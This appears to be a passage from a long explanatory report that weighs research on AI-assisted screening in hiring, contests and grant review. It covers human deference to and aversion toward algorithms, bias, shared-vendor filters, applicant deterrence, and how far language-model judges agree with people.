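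Collins also reads the figures another way, as a sign that the recruiters interfered too much. The better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own, and the recruiters' overrides brought this down to 74 per cent. In the model, checking always leads to the right answer, but the recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, less often than even the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua notes that effort could improve accuracy without making it perfect, and that the basic conflict would remain. That conflict would matter most in jobs where a careful reader can see something that the algorithm cannot.

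### When people ignore good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement or another person's. For example, recruiters knew from their instructions that Dell'Acqua's perfect AI was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15 per cent of cases and were wrong each time.

The largest of these experiments found that aversion was the main problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the hiring version, participants chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if the person they chose had done well at adding numbers. Some had help from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, some from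 a "generic" AI that used both, and some had no AI. The generic AI favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the gap between the grades was large. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

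Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory generic AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. People can reject nearly half of an algorithm's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a slight influence on many decisions is enough to change who is chosen overall. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove that an employer's managers are correcting the algorithm.

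Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that overrides can lead to worse hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues (2018). Where managers more often made exceptions to job test results, the people they hired tended to do worse. This is a correlation, and the review warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better.

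Whether people follow or reject an algorithm depends partly on the task. Cecil and colleagues review research in which people accepted algorithmic advice more readily on logical problems with measurable outcomes. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux cite studies in which people preferred human advice on subjective or moral questions, and others in which seeing an algorithm make a mistake reduced people's trust in it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were happy to use AI to analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to rely on it to judge an applicant's softer qualities.

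These attitudes do not explain why Wilson's participants followed the AI so closely, since they suggest aversion to algorithms in hiring. A likely reason is that the participants had little else to go on, with four similar résumés and about a minute for each. Gaudeul and colleagues, by contrast, first asked participants which characteristics they preferred and then showed them a table of their own answers, which gave them a basis for disagreeing with the AI. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

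The same person can also both follow bad advice and reject good advice, as Cecil's recruiters did. Encouraging such recruiters to be more sceptical would help them correct some mistakes but also lead them to reject more good advice. They would do better only if they got better at telling good advice from bad, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the feedback to learn this.

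### Candidates whom the reviewer never sees

In all of these experiments, participants could look at every candidate, including those the algorithm had marked down, so the results cover errors of commission but not the omissions that a hard filter causes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Showing a reviewer all the rejected files would make rescues possible, but it would also bring back many unsuitable applicants. Suppose that 10 of the 980 rejections are wrong and that the reviewer overrides right and wrong advice as often as Cecil's recruiters did. The reviewer would rescue about six of the ten wrongly rejected applicants, but would also return about 280 of the 970 whom the algorithm had rightly rejected. Somebody would then have to cut the list again. These override rates come from a pool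 in which half the applicants were suitable, so real reviewers might behave differently, but even a much lower rate of mistaken overrides would return far more unsuitable applicants than suitable ones.

The experiments also simplify how recruiters use these tools. On the recruiting platform studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations. Many current tools can give written reasons for their recommendations, and these may be more persuasive than a tick or a grade. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that the way a tool presents its output can make unsupported reasons look authoritative, and recommends testing people with and without such reasons.

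It is hard to say how the low stakes affected the results. The participants risked at most a small payment and would never meet the applicants. A real manager has to work with the person hired, so they have a good reason to read the shortlisted files carefully. They have much less reason to search the rejected files, where mistakes go unnoticed.

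## Who gets hired when algorithms screen real applicants?

Studies of real recruitment involve higher stakes than these experiments, although their records usually end before anyone is hired. They also cover people whom an experiment with one employer and a fixed set of résumés leaves out, such as those who fail one filter after another or who decide not to apply when they see that an AI will judge their application.

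### Searching beyond the algorithm's list

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers compared three ways of finding candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, every search has opened with an optional list of 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of them and searched only by hand for the rest.

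The researchers measured gender bias by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and 0.8 means women had four-fifths of men's chance. To calculate the ratio for the algorithm alone, they used the top names on its list, taking as many as the recruiter had contacted.

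| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter searching by hand | 0.81 |
| Recruiter using the list and then searching | 0.85 |
| – candidates taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found in the later search | 0.88 |

The combination came closest to parity, mainly because of the people recruiters found after looking at the list. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and difficulty of the job, so the vacancies where they used it differed from those where they didn't. The algorithm's own top names had a ratio of 0.71 where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't use it. The type of vacancy could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

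A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination either, because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. When the researchers compared candidates only within each field, women were still under-represented in 74 of 87 fields. It is unclear how recruiters came closer to parity than the algorithm, since the search results hide names, photos and gender. Closer reading may have helped. In manual searches, the ratio was 0.69 for the candidates who appeared on the recruiter's screen and 0.81 for those the recruiter contacted.

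The most balanced results therefore came from searching the whole database after seeing the list, which a hard filter would not allow.

### AI scores and later employment

Gender balance is a poor measure of whether a screening method finds good candidates. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with a field experiment led from Monash University. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked many of the applicants to record answers to five standard questions, and 1,019 of those who did form the main sample. A widely used commercial AI tool scored transcripts of the answers, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings on the same criteria.

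About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found around 80 per cent of them. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average applicant and one in the top sixth.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
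| In work, if previously unemployed | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

About 44 per cent of applicants had a new job or role, and the chance was about 51 per cent for those with an AI score one standard deviation above average. The recruiters' scores had no clear relation to the other two outcomes. The AI predicted better than the recruiters, but neither predicted well. The AI's scores explained 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 per cent.

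The correlation between the AI's scores and the recruiters' was only 0.43, so they often disagreed. But the recruiters' scores added very little information beyond the AI's about who would get a new job. After accounting for the AI score, a higher recruiter's score went with only a 0.9-percentage-point higher chance of a new job. For a separate tool's score of the applicant's CV, the difference was about 5 points.

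The recruiters' scoring habits may explain part of this. Recruiters who liked an applicant's first answer tended to like the other four, whereas the AI's scores varied more from answer to answer. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day and became less predictive. They used a few favourite marks so often that many applicants tied.

The recruiters and the AI would have produced different shortlists. Men made up 63 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter but 48 per cent of the AI's. Applicants from under-represented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 30 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 37 per cent of the AI's.

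These results count against the view that more human discretion is always better, as does Hoffman and colleagues' finding that managers who overrode job test results more often tended to make worse hires. But the recruiters in this experiment had little discretion. They filled in a standard scoring form for a fixed wage and could not ask follow-up questions. A manager who interviews 20 people for a job on their own team can learn much more about them.

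The outcome also does not measure job performance, because LinkedIn shows only whether applicants found work anywhere. More than 60 per cent of the hundred largest US companies used the same interview platform, so the same AI may have scored some applicants again when they applied elsewhere. In that case, its scores would have predicted who got jobs partly because they influenced hiring decisions.

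### When employers share a filter

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so their errors coincide. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer's algorithm rejects half of them. If the ten algorithms decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten employers use the same filter, the chance is 1 in 2.

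| | Ten independent filters | One identical filter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass at each employer | 500 | 500 |
| Average rejections per applicant | 5 | 5 |
| Applicants rejected by all ten | about 1 | 500 |

None of the ten employers could see this difference in its own records, but it matters a great deal to applicant 412. If one employer wrongly rejects the applicant, independent filters leave nine more chances to reach a human, while an identical filter repeats the mistake at all ten employers.

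*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, whose short online games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models marked 41.8 per cent of applications "do not recommend". The researchers count this as a rejection because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further, but the researchers could not observe what each employer did.

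They counted how many people were rejected from every position they applied for. They then estimated the rate expected by chance, which is how often the same positions would all end in rejection if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied for each one. The actual rate was higher no matter how many positions people applied for. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all of them. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent, though this comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions.

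The paper's most prominent figure is that 4 per cent of those who applied for ten positions failed at all ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so 4 per cent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is based on more than 35,000 people.

Different companies shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were screened by the same one twice. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. An applicant who played badly once could have those results counted in every application during that time.

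Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier study in which researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what chance would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithms. But the earlier researchers had made their applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of applicants' quality, the data cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes, or how many a shared vendor caused. In *Q&A*, an interview by Smith (2026), Bana said that the paper contains no causal evidence.

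A simulation suggests that the excluded applicants could have passed other models. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and everyone passed at least 52. In practice, people apply for a much narrower range of jobs. When the researchers restricted applicants to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Passing only gave applicants a chance that a recruiter would consider them.

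The study also found racial disparities that did not appear in the vendor's published figures. Under US regulators' four-fifths rule, a selection method may deserve investigation if one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants passed, which is well within the rule. But overall pass rates may look equal even if a vendor's models favour one group for warehouse jobs and another for finance jobs, because the opposite biases can cancel out.

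When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell short of the standard for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had passed at the rate of the most successful group in these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have got through. The figures cover only the applicants who stated their race, about 40 per cent of the total.

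The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the employees used as examples were not very diverse. Such a disparity does not by itself make a filter illegal. Whether a vendor can be liable is a further question, raised in the litigation over Workday's screening software.

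### People who never apply

Some people drop out before any filter can reject them. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment on this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Participants did an arithmetic task and then wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance. They could take a guaranteed £4 or apply for a "job" that paid £16 if their application ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise. Each participant made this choice once for each of four kinds of evaluation.

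| Who evaluated the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| AI, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| AI only | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Both women and men applied less often when the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, evaluated applicants alone. When a human made the final decision with the AI's advice, the declines were too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the evaluator the applicant's gender made no clear difference.

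Suppose an employer would attract 500 women and 500 men if people evaluated the applications. If AI evaluation deterred the same proportions of women and men as in the experiment, about 431 women and 452 men would apply. An audit of the employer's filter would miss the other 117 people because they never applied.

The paper describes the effect as stronger for women, but this is less certain than the overall decline. Participants had also chosen between a fixed rate for each correct sum and a tournament in which only the best of four earned anything. Most of the decline came from people who avoided the tournament, and among them it was similar for men (4.5 points) and women (4.2 points). But the women in this group may have had more to lose by staying away. They expected GPT-4o to give them 5.9 out of 10 on average, and it gave them 6.2, compared with 4.9 for men who avoided the tournament.

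Evidence from real vacancies is mixed. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite earlier field research by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the proportion of women among the top applicants for technology jobs. In the Monash experiment, the format of the interview affected participation far more than whether a person or an AI would judge it. Among applicants asked only to confirm their interest, 85 per cent did so. Among those invited to a live online interview, 68 per cent took part, and among those asked for a recorded one, 40 per cent completed it. Telling applicants that an AI would assess the recording lowered completion by a further 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

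Recorded interviews also put off strong applicants. Of the applicants whose CV scores were in the top tenth, 92 per cent confirmed their interest but only 44 per cent completed a recording. In a follow-up survey with hypothetical invitations, people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and assumed that the employer had invited more competitors. An employer with an accurate AI tool could therefore still lose many of its best candidates before the tool assessed them.

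### From the shortlist to the job

None of these studies follows applicants through an algorithm's filter to one employer's final choice. Jobindex does not know whom its clients hire, the pymetrics data end with a recommendation, and the Monash researchers checked whether applicants found a job at any employer.

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an interview with an AI, which 1,108 completed. Some recruiters saw the AI's report on the interview as well as the résumé, while others saw only the résumé. Among candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, 46 per cent passed a blind final interview, compared with 29 per cent of those shortlisted from résumés alone. The difference is large, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Passing the interview also doesn't mean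 that a candidate got the job or would do it well.

Hoffman and colleagues had data on the people firms hired, but not on how the rejected applicants would have performed. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the filter and see how they perform. An employer would have to combine results from many vacancies to learn much. If ten of the 980 rejections were mistakes, a random sample of 20 rejected applicants would probably include none of them.

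## How do algorithms change the judging of contests?

The judges' opinion decides who wins a contest, so there is usually no later check on their choice like the one an employer gets from watching a new employee work. Good judges also often disagree, which makes it harder to tell when an algorithm has wrongly removed an entry. Contests have an advantage for research because many people can assess the same entry, some with an algorithm's advice and some without.

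### An experiment at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology that addresses social problems. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applicants. Staff screen out roughly half of the entries, external judges choose finalists from the rest, and a panel of experts picks the winners. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the staff screening, using a random sample of 48 of the 531 entries to that year's Global Health Equity Challenge.

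MIT Solve's screeners ask whether an application is complete and intelligible, whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, whether it depends on technology, and whether it is good enough to deserve a judge's time. An entry must meet all five criteria. The screeners regard the prototype, challenge and technology criteria as objective and the other two as matters of opinion.

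The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 estimate how likely each entry was to meet each criterion. Any estimate below 75 per cent led to a recommendation to fail the entry. They chose that threshold because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries, and failed 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

The participants were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, most of them business students. Each worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. They made 3,002 decisions, or about 63 for each entry. The table shows the percentage of these decisions that passed an entry.

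| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3 | 56.0 | 44.5 |
| All entries | 68.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |

Screeners who saw GPT-4's advice, with or without written reasons, failed entries 9 percentage points more often than unaided screeners. The reasons made no clear difference to how often screeners followed advice to pass an entry or to fail it on objective criteria. When GPT-4 advised failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed the advice about 12 points more often if it came with reasons. They had most cause to disagree in these cases, since unaided screeners passed three-quarters of the same entries. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's reasons are plausible text and not a record of how it reached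 its verdict, so screeners may have deferred to a fluent paragraph that contained no new evidence.

GPT-4's advice shifted experts' decisions about as much as non-experts', except when it recommended passing an entry and gave reasons. In those cases, non-experts became about 16 percentage points more likely to pass the entry, and experts only about 3. Experts already passed more of these entries without help, so the advice had less room to change their decisions.

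The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the staff, as a rough measure of how actively people examined an entry. They report that people who clicked more were more likely to override a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria, especially when it came with reasons, but their estimates support a weaker claim. Among unaided screeners, those who clicked more passed these entries much less often. Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more also passed them less often, but the difference was much smaller. The advice therefore seems to have had less effect on the active screeners, but they did not pass more of these entries than the others. Clicks also don't show whether a person is checking the entry or looking for grounds to reject it.

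### Stricter screening and better screening

Screeners aided by GPT-4 became stricter because GPT-4 was strict. It was instructed to reject any entry that did not clearly meet the criterion, and it passed 42 per cent of entries. In interviews, MIT Solve's screeners said that people often give an entry the benefit of the doubt. A more lenient threshold for GPT-4 might have made the aided screeners more lenient too.

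A lower pass rate is not evidence of better judgement. Suppose that 50 of 100 entries deserve to advance, and that unaided screeners pass 68, including 40 of the deserving ones. With algorithmic advice, they pass 59. If all nine extra rejections are undeserving entries, the judges still receive 40 deserving ones and have less to read. If all nine are deserving, the judges receive only 31 deserving entries, even though the pass rate is the same.

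Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 entries separately. Entries that unaided screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they failed. The gap was 0.37 points for screeners who saw only recommendations and 0.31 for those who also saw reasons. The corresponding gaps for feasibility were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44. The advice seems to have helped people separate stronger entries from weaker ones, although the differences are small on a scale where typical ratings lay between 3 and 4. No unaided group was told to pass only half of the entries, so some of the gain may have come from the stricter standard rather than GPT-4's judgement.

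The case for adding reasons is weaker. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) concluded that both aided groups outperformed the unaided one, but that reasons increased compliance without improving quality. They warned that reasons might lead people to reject promising but unconventional entries. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports from a further analysis that reasons substantially increased false rejections, measured against an expert panel's views. People corrected fewer wrongful rejections because they accepted the written reasons instead of checking the application.

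Lane and colleagues suggest letting a model screen entries on the objective criteria before people see them. *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, the Foster School of Business' interview with Boussioux, argues that this frees people for more nuanced decisions. It would also turn the model's advice into a hard filter. GPT-4 failed 11 entries on objective criteria, and unaided screeners passed those entries 41 per cent of the time. Some of those passes were probably too generous, but the criteria are less factual than the word "objective" suggests. To apply the technology criterion, for example, GPT-4 had to decide whether a project would still work without its technology.

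### How well models agree with judges

GPT-4 and the unaided screeners reached the same verdict 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent expected by chance, given how often each passed entries. Once screeners could see the recommendations, agreement rose to 73 per cent, or 75 per cent with reasons. Much of this agreement came from people following the model, so an organiser who measured agreement only after introducing the tool might wrongly take it as proof that the model and the screeners would reach the same verdicts independently.

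Newer models come closer to people's independent judgements. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators and two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, compared pairs of research ideas and could declare a tie.

| Who compared the ideas | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Two people | 44% |
| A person and a model | 64% or 65%, depending on the model |
| The two models | 82% |

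Directly opposed preferences were rare in every pairing, at 10 per cent or less, so in most disagreements one side called a tie. The figure for two people is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent, but the two models still agreed with each other far more than two people did, even though rival companies had built them. A contest that replaced five first readers with five models might therefore get much less varied judgements than it expected.

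In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer scientists. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8 per cent of the time. Of the 14 models tested as judges, the best matched the experts' preferences 72.56 per cent of the time, and most scored below 70 per cent. These figures come from different measures, so they do not show that the best model agreed with experts more often than experts agreed with one another. The models had particular trouble judging feasibility, which suggests that they struggled to spot proposals that sounded plausible but had weak methods.

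Comparisons of this kind can make a model look better than it is, because researchers often measure it against the pooled verdict of several people, which averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this by setting one human rater aside and comparing both that person and the model with the rest of the panel. On three sets of software engineering tasks, such as judging summaries of code, the best models from the original studies scored below the human overall. Results may differ for contest entries, but the same check would be suitable for them.

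When a model disagrees with people, the people may be wrong. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had several language models, 346 managers and three investors predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.74 for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.04 and 0.45 for people. The model put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human forecaster. Teams of people and models did no better than the best model alone, which fits Donahue and colleagues' finding that adding a person's judgment to a much more accurate algorithm can make the result less accurate.

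Contest organisers should be careful in applying this result, because 30 projects is a small sample and money raised measures popularity with backers. Judges of a social innovation prize or a short story prize may want to reward entries that a market would overlook, so poor sales later would not be evidence that they had chosen wrongly.

### How the depth of the cut affects the winner

Average agreement is also a poor guide to the entry that matters most to a contest. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear had two of Anthropic's Claude models score 57 essays from a review-writing contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers rate the entries. The models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking, and the models' top five included four of the five finalists in the sample.

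The models ranked the fifth finalist, an essay about early clinical trials, 19th, so even a filter that kept their top 18 would have removed it. The essay appealed, philosophybear suspects, to the blog's many readers with a medical background. The sample included no overall winners because the blogger had left out long essays and one that its author had withdrawn.

A simple model shows how much the depth of the cut matters. Suppose that a contest receives 1,000 entries, and that the judges would choose a particular favourite if they read them all. Both the judges' ratings and the algorithm's scores follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The best of 1,000 entries typically lies about 3.24 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between scores and ratings is r, and an entry needs a score of c to survive the cut, then

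P(favourite survives) = Φ((3.24r − c) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Keeping 20 of the 1,000 entries corresponds to a c of about 2.05, and keeping half of them to a c of 0.

| Entries kept | Favourite survives if r = 0.5 | Favourite survives if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 72% |
| 50 | 49% | 88% |
| 100 | 65% | 96% |
| 200 | 82% | 99% |
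| 500 | 97% | over 99% |

The higher correlation is about what philosophybear found. The lower one is close to the 0.52 that Csaszar and colleagues cite from earlier work comparing a language model's ratings of start-up pitches with venture capitalists' ratings. With such moderate agreement, a filter that keeps half of the entries, as MIT Solve's staff do, would rarely lose the favourite, but one that keeps 20 would lose it more than two times in three. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize makes a cut nearly as deep with human readers, who run a similar risk of losing the favourite if their tastes agree only moderately with the judges'.

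Keeping 200 entries instead of 20 would raise the favourite's chance from 31 to 82 per cent, but the judges would have ten times as much to read. An organiser could give the longer list to a second group of human readers before the judges see it.

The model also treats the algorithm's errors as random. If the algorithm consistently underrates one kind of entry, such as stories in an unusual form, a favourite of that kind has a worse chance than the table shows. philosophybear found hints that the Claude models gave unconventional essays more extreme scores, both high and low, but the sample was too small to establish a difference from human readers.

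### Reading applications in score order

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University used a language model in a real selection round for a summer research programme, which resembles a contest in its volume of applications and its reliance on written statements. About 3,000 students applied for 2026. Fixed rules, including a minimum grade average and a statement of at least 450 words, reduced the pool to about 1,200. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining statement out of 18 and quoted passages to justify the scores. This took about 4.6 hours and cost $25.

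A coordinator reviewed the applicants in order of total score and flagged the promising ones. The university stresses that the model shortlisted nobody and that human review is essential. But the coordinator finished in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant, and the statements were roughly 500 to 2,000 words long. In 12 seconds a reviewer can check whether a quoted passage supports a score, which the team counts as a benefit of the design, but can't find merit in parts of the statement that the model did not quote.

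When the team compared scores from three OpenAI models, the scores also varied most at the bottom of the list, where a reader working in score order is likely to pay least attention. The gap between an applicant's highest and lowest scores averaged about 2 points or less if GPT-5.2 gave the applicant 13 points or more, and 4 or more if it gave fewer than 10. One was a smaller model that the team considered inadequate for the task, so these gaps probably overstate the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's own scores. The team did not formally compare any model's scores with those of human graders, so the number of false rejections is unknown.

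Using a model also changed what the programme looked for. Its earlier scoring guide rewarded qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". The team replaced these with features that are easier to observe, such as whether applicants mention both their interest in science and their motivation to continue in it. This made the model's scores more consistent and easier for the coordinator to verify. However, the new guide may favour students who know what such a statement should mention.

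### Algorithms that assign the judges

The Harvard President's Innovation Challenge, which awards more than $500,000 a year to start-ups founded by students and alumni, has used an algorithm to decide who judges each entry. According to *Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2025), an internal committee first chose the semi-finalists. The algorithm then compared each venture's description with each judge's profile, using both distinctive keywords and overall meaning. It assigned judges so that the panel for the worst-matched venture was as suitable as possible. The 2025 competition had 231 judges and 101 ventures, and the organisers wanted 12 judges for each venture and no more than seven ventures for each judge.

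To test the algorithm, the researchers asked judges to rate how well their expertise fitted the ventures they received, without telling them whether a person or the algorithm had made the match. Across 309 pairings, the algorithm's matches averaged 3.90 out of 5 and the human administrator's averaged 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matching took several hours with the algorithm, compared with a week previously.

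Each judge sees only a few of the 101 ventures, so the algorithm narrows what an individual judge can choose. But it removes no venture from the competition, and every venture still gets 12 judges. It can influence the result through the make-up of the panels. A medical start-up, for example, might do better with a panel of doctors than with one of investors. The study measured how well judges thought they fitted their ventures, but did not test whether the two methods would have produced different winners. An organiser could find out by giving some ventures two panels, one assigned by each method, and comparing the verdicts.

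## What happens when algorithms screen papers and grant proposals?

Research funders and scientific conferences ask experts to judge a fast-growing number of long, technical documents. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 funders around the world received on average 57 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to the UK's main public research funder have risen by more than 80 per cent in seven years, while the number of grants it awards has halved.

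Expert reviewers also disagree a great deal. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which different reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2. At that level, the average of three reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.43 with the average of three others' (3 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2)), so a second panel would often choose different proposals. Past scores are therefore noisy training data for an algorithm, and its designers usually have nothing better to test it against.

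### A filter trained on past scores

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona, uses an algorithm to help remove weak biomedical proposals before peer review. Its health research programme offers grants of up to €1 million and has typically received 500 to 700 proposals a year, funding about one in twenty. Outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 teams go on to interviews. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the filter works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the Foundation and its contractors, but their account is fairly candid.

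The Foundation trained three language models on the full text of past proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. For the 2023 call, the classes corresponded to scores below 5.54, from 5.54 to 6.19, and above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees then check each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

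Removing a proposal therefore requires three models and two people to agree. The models' agreement offers less protection than it seems to, because two of them are variants of the same model and all three were trained on the same proposals. In a test on 546 proposals, at least one model flagged 216, at least two flagged 160, and all three flagged 116. Each model flagged 164 on average, or 30 per cent, so if they had flagged proposals independently, all three would have flagged only about 15 of the same ones (0.3³ × 546). Much of the extra agreement presumably reflects real weaknesses in the proposals, but some may come from errors the models share.

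The models identify statistical similarities between a new proposal and past ones without applying any criteria of scientific quality, so they may flag a good proposal because it is unusual. The Foundation told the experts about this and made it their job to recognise such proposals.

Retraining could make the problem worse. The Foundation planned to update the models every year, treating proposals that the filter had removed as further examples of the bottom group, even though they had no peer review scores. A false rejection would then train the models to reject similar proposals, unless the experts who curate the data noticed the mistake.

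### Two grants the experts would have refused

In 2022, the Foundation tested the filter without acting on its results. All 546 proposals went through the usual peer review, so the Foundation could see what happened to the ones the filter would have removed.

The experts checked all 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged, plus 13 that none had flagged. They would have kept 30 of the 116 proposals that all three models flagged, leaving 86 for removal. None of the 30 reached the interviews.

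The experts would also have discarded two proposals that the Foundation went on to fund. The algorithm had flagged one of them, and both experts confirmed the rejection. The peer reviewers were divided about this proposal because some thought its impact would be too local. The other was one of the 13 that no model had flagged, so in a live call the algorithm would have sent it straight to peer review without the experts seeing it.

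Deference to the algorithm could explain the first mistake, but the second looks more like ordinary human error. Both proposals differed greatly from the usual winners, and experts who know past winners well may distrust an unfamiliar project for much the same reason as a model trained on those winners. Deference may still have contributed to the second mistake. The experts knew their batch contained a few unflagged proposals, but 216 of the 229 had at least one flag, so they could easily have assumed this one did too.

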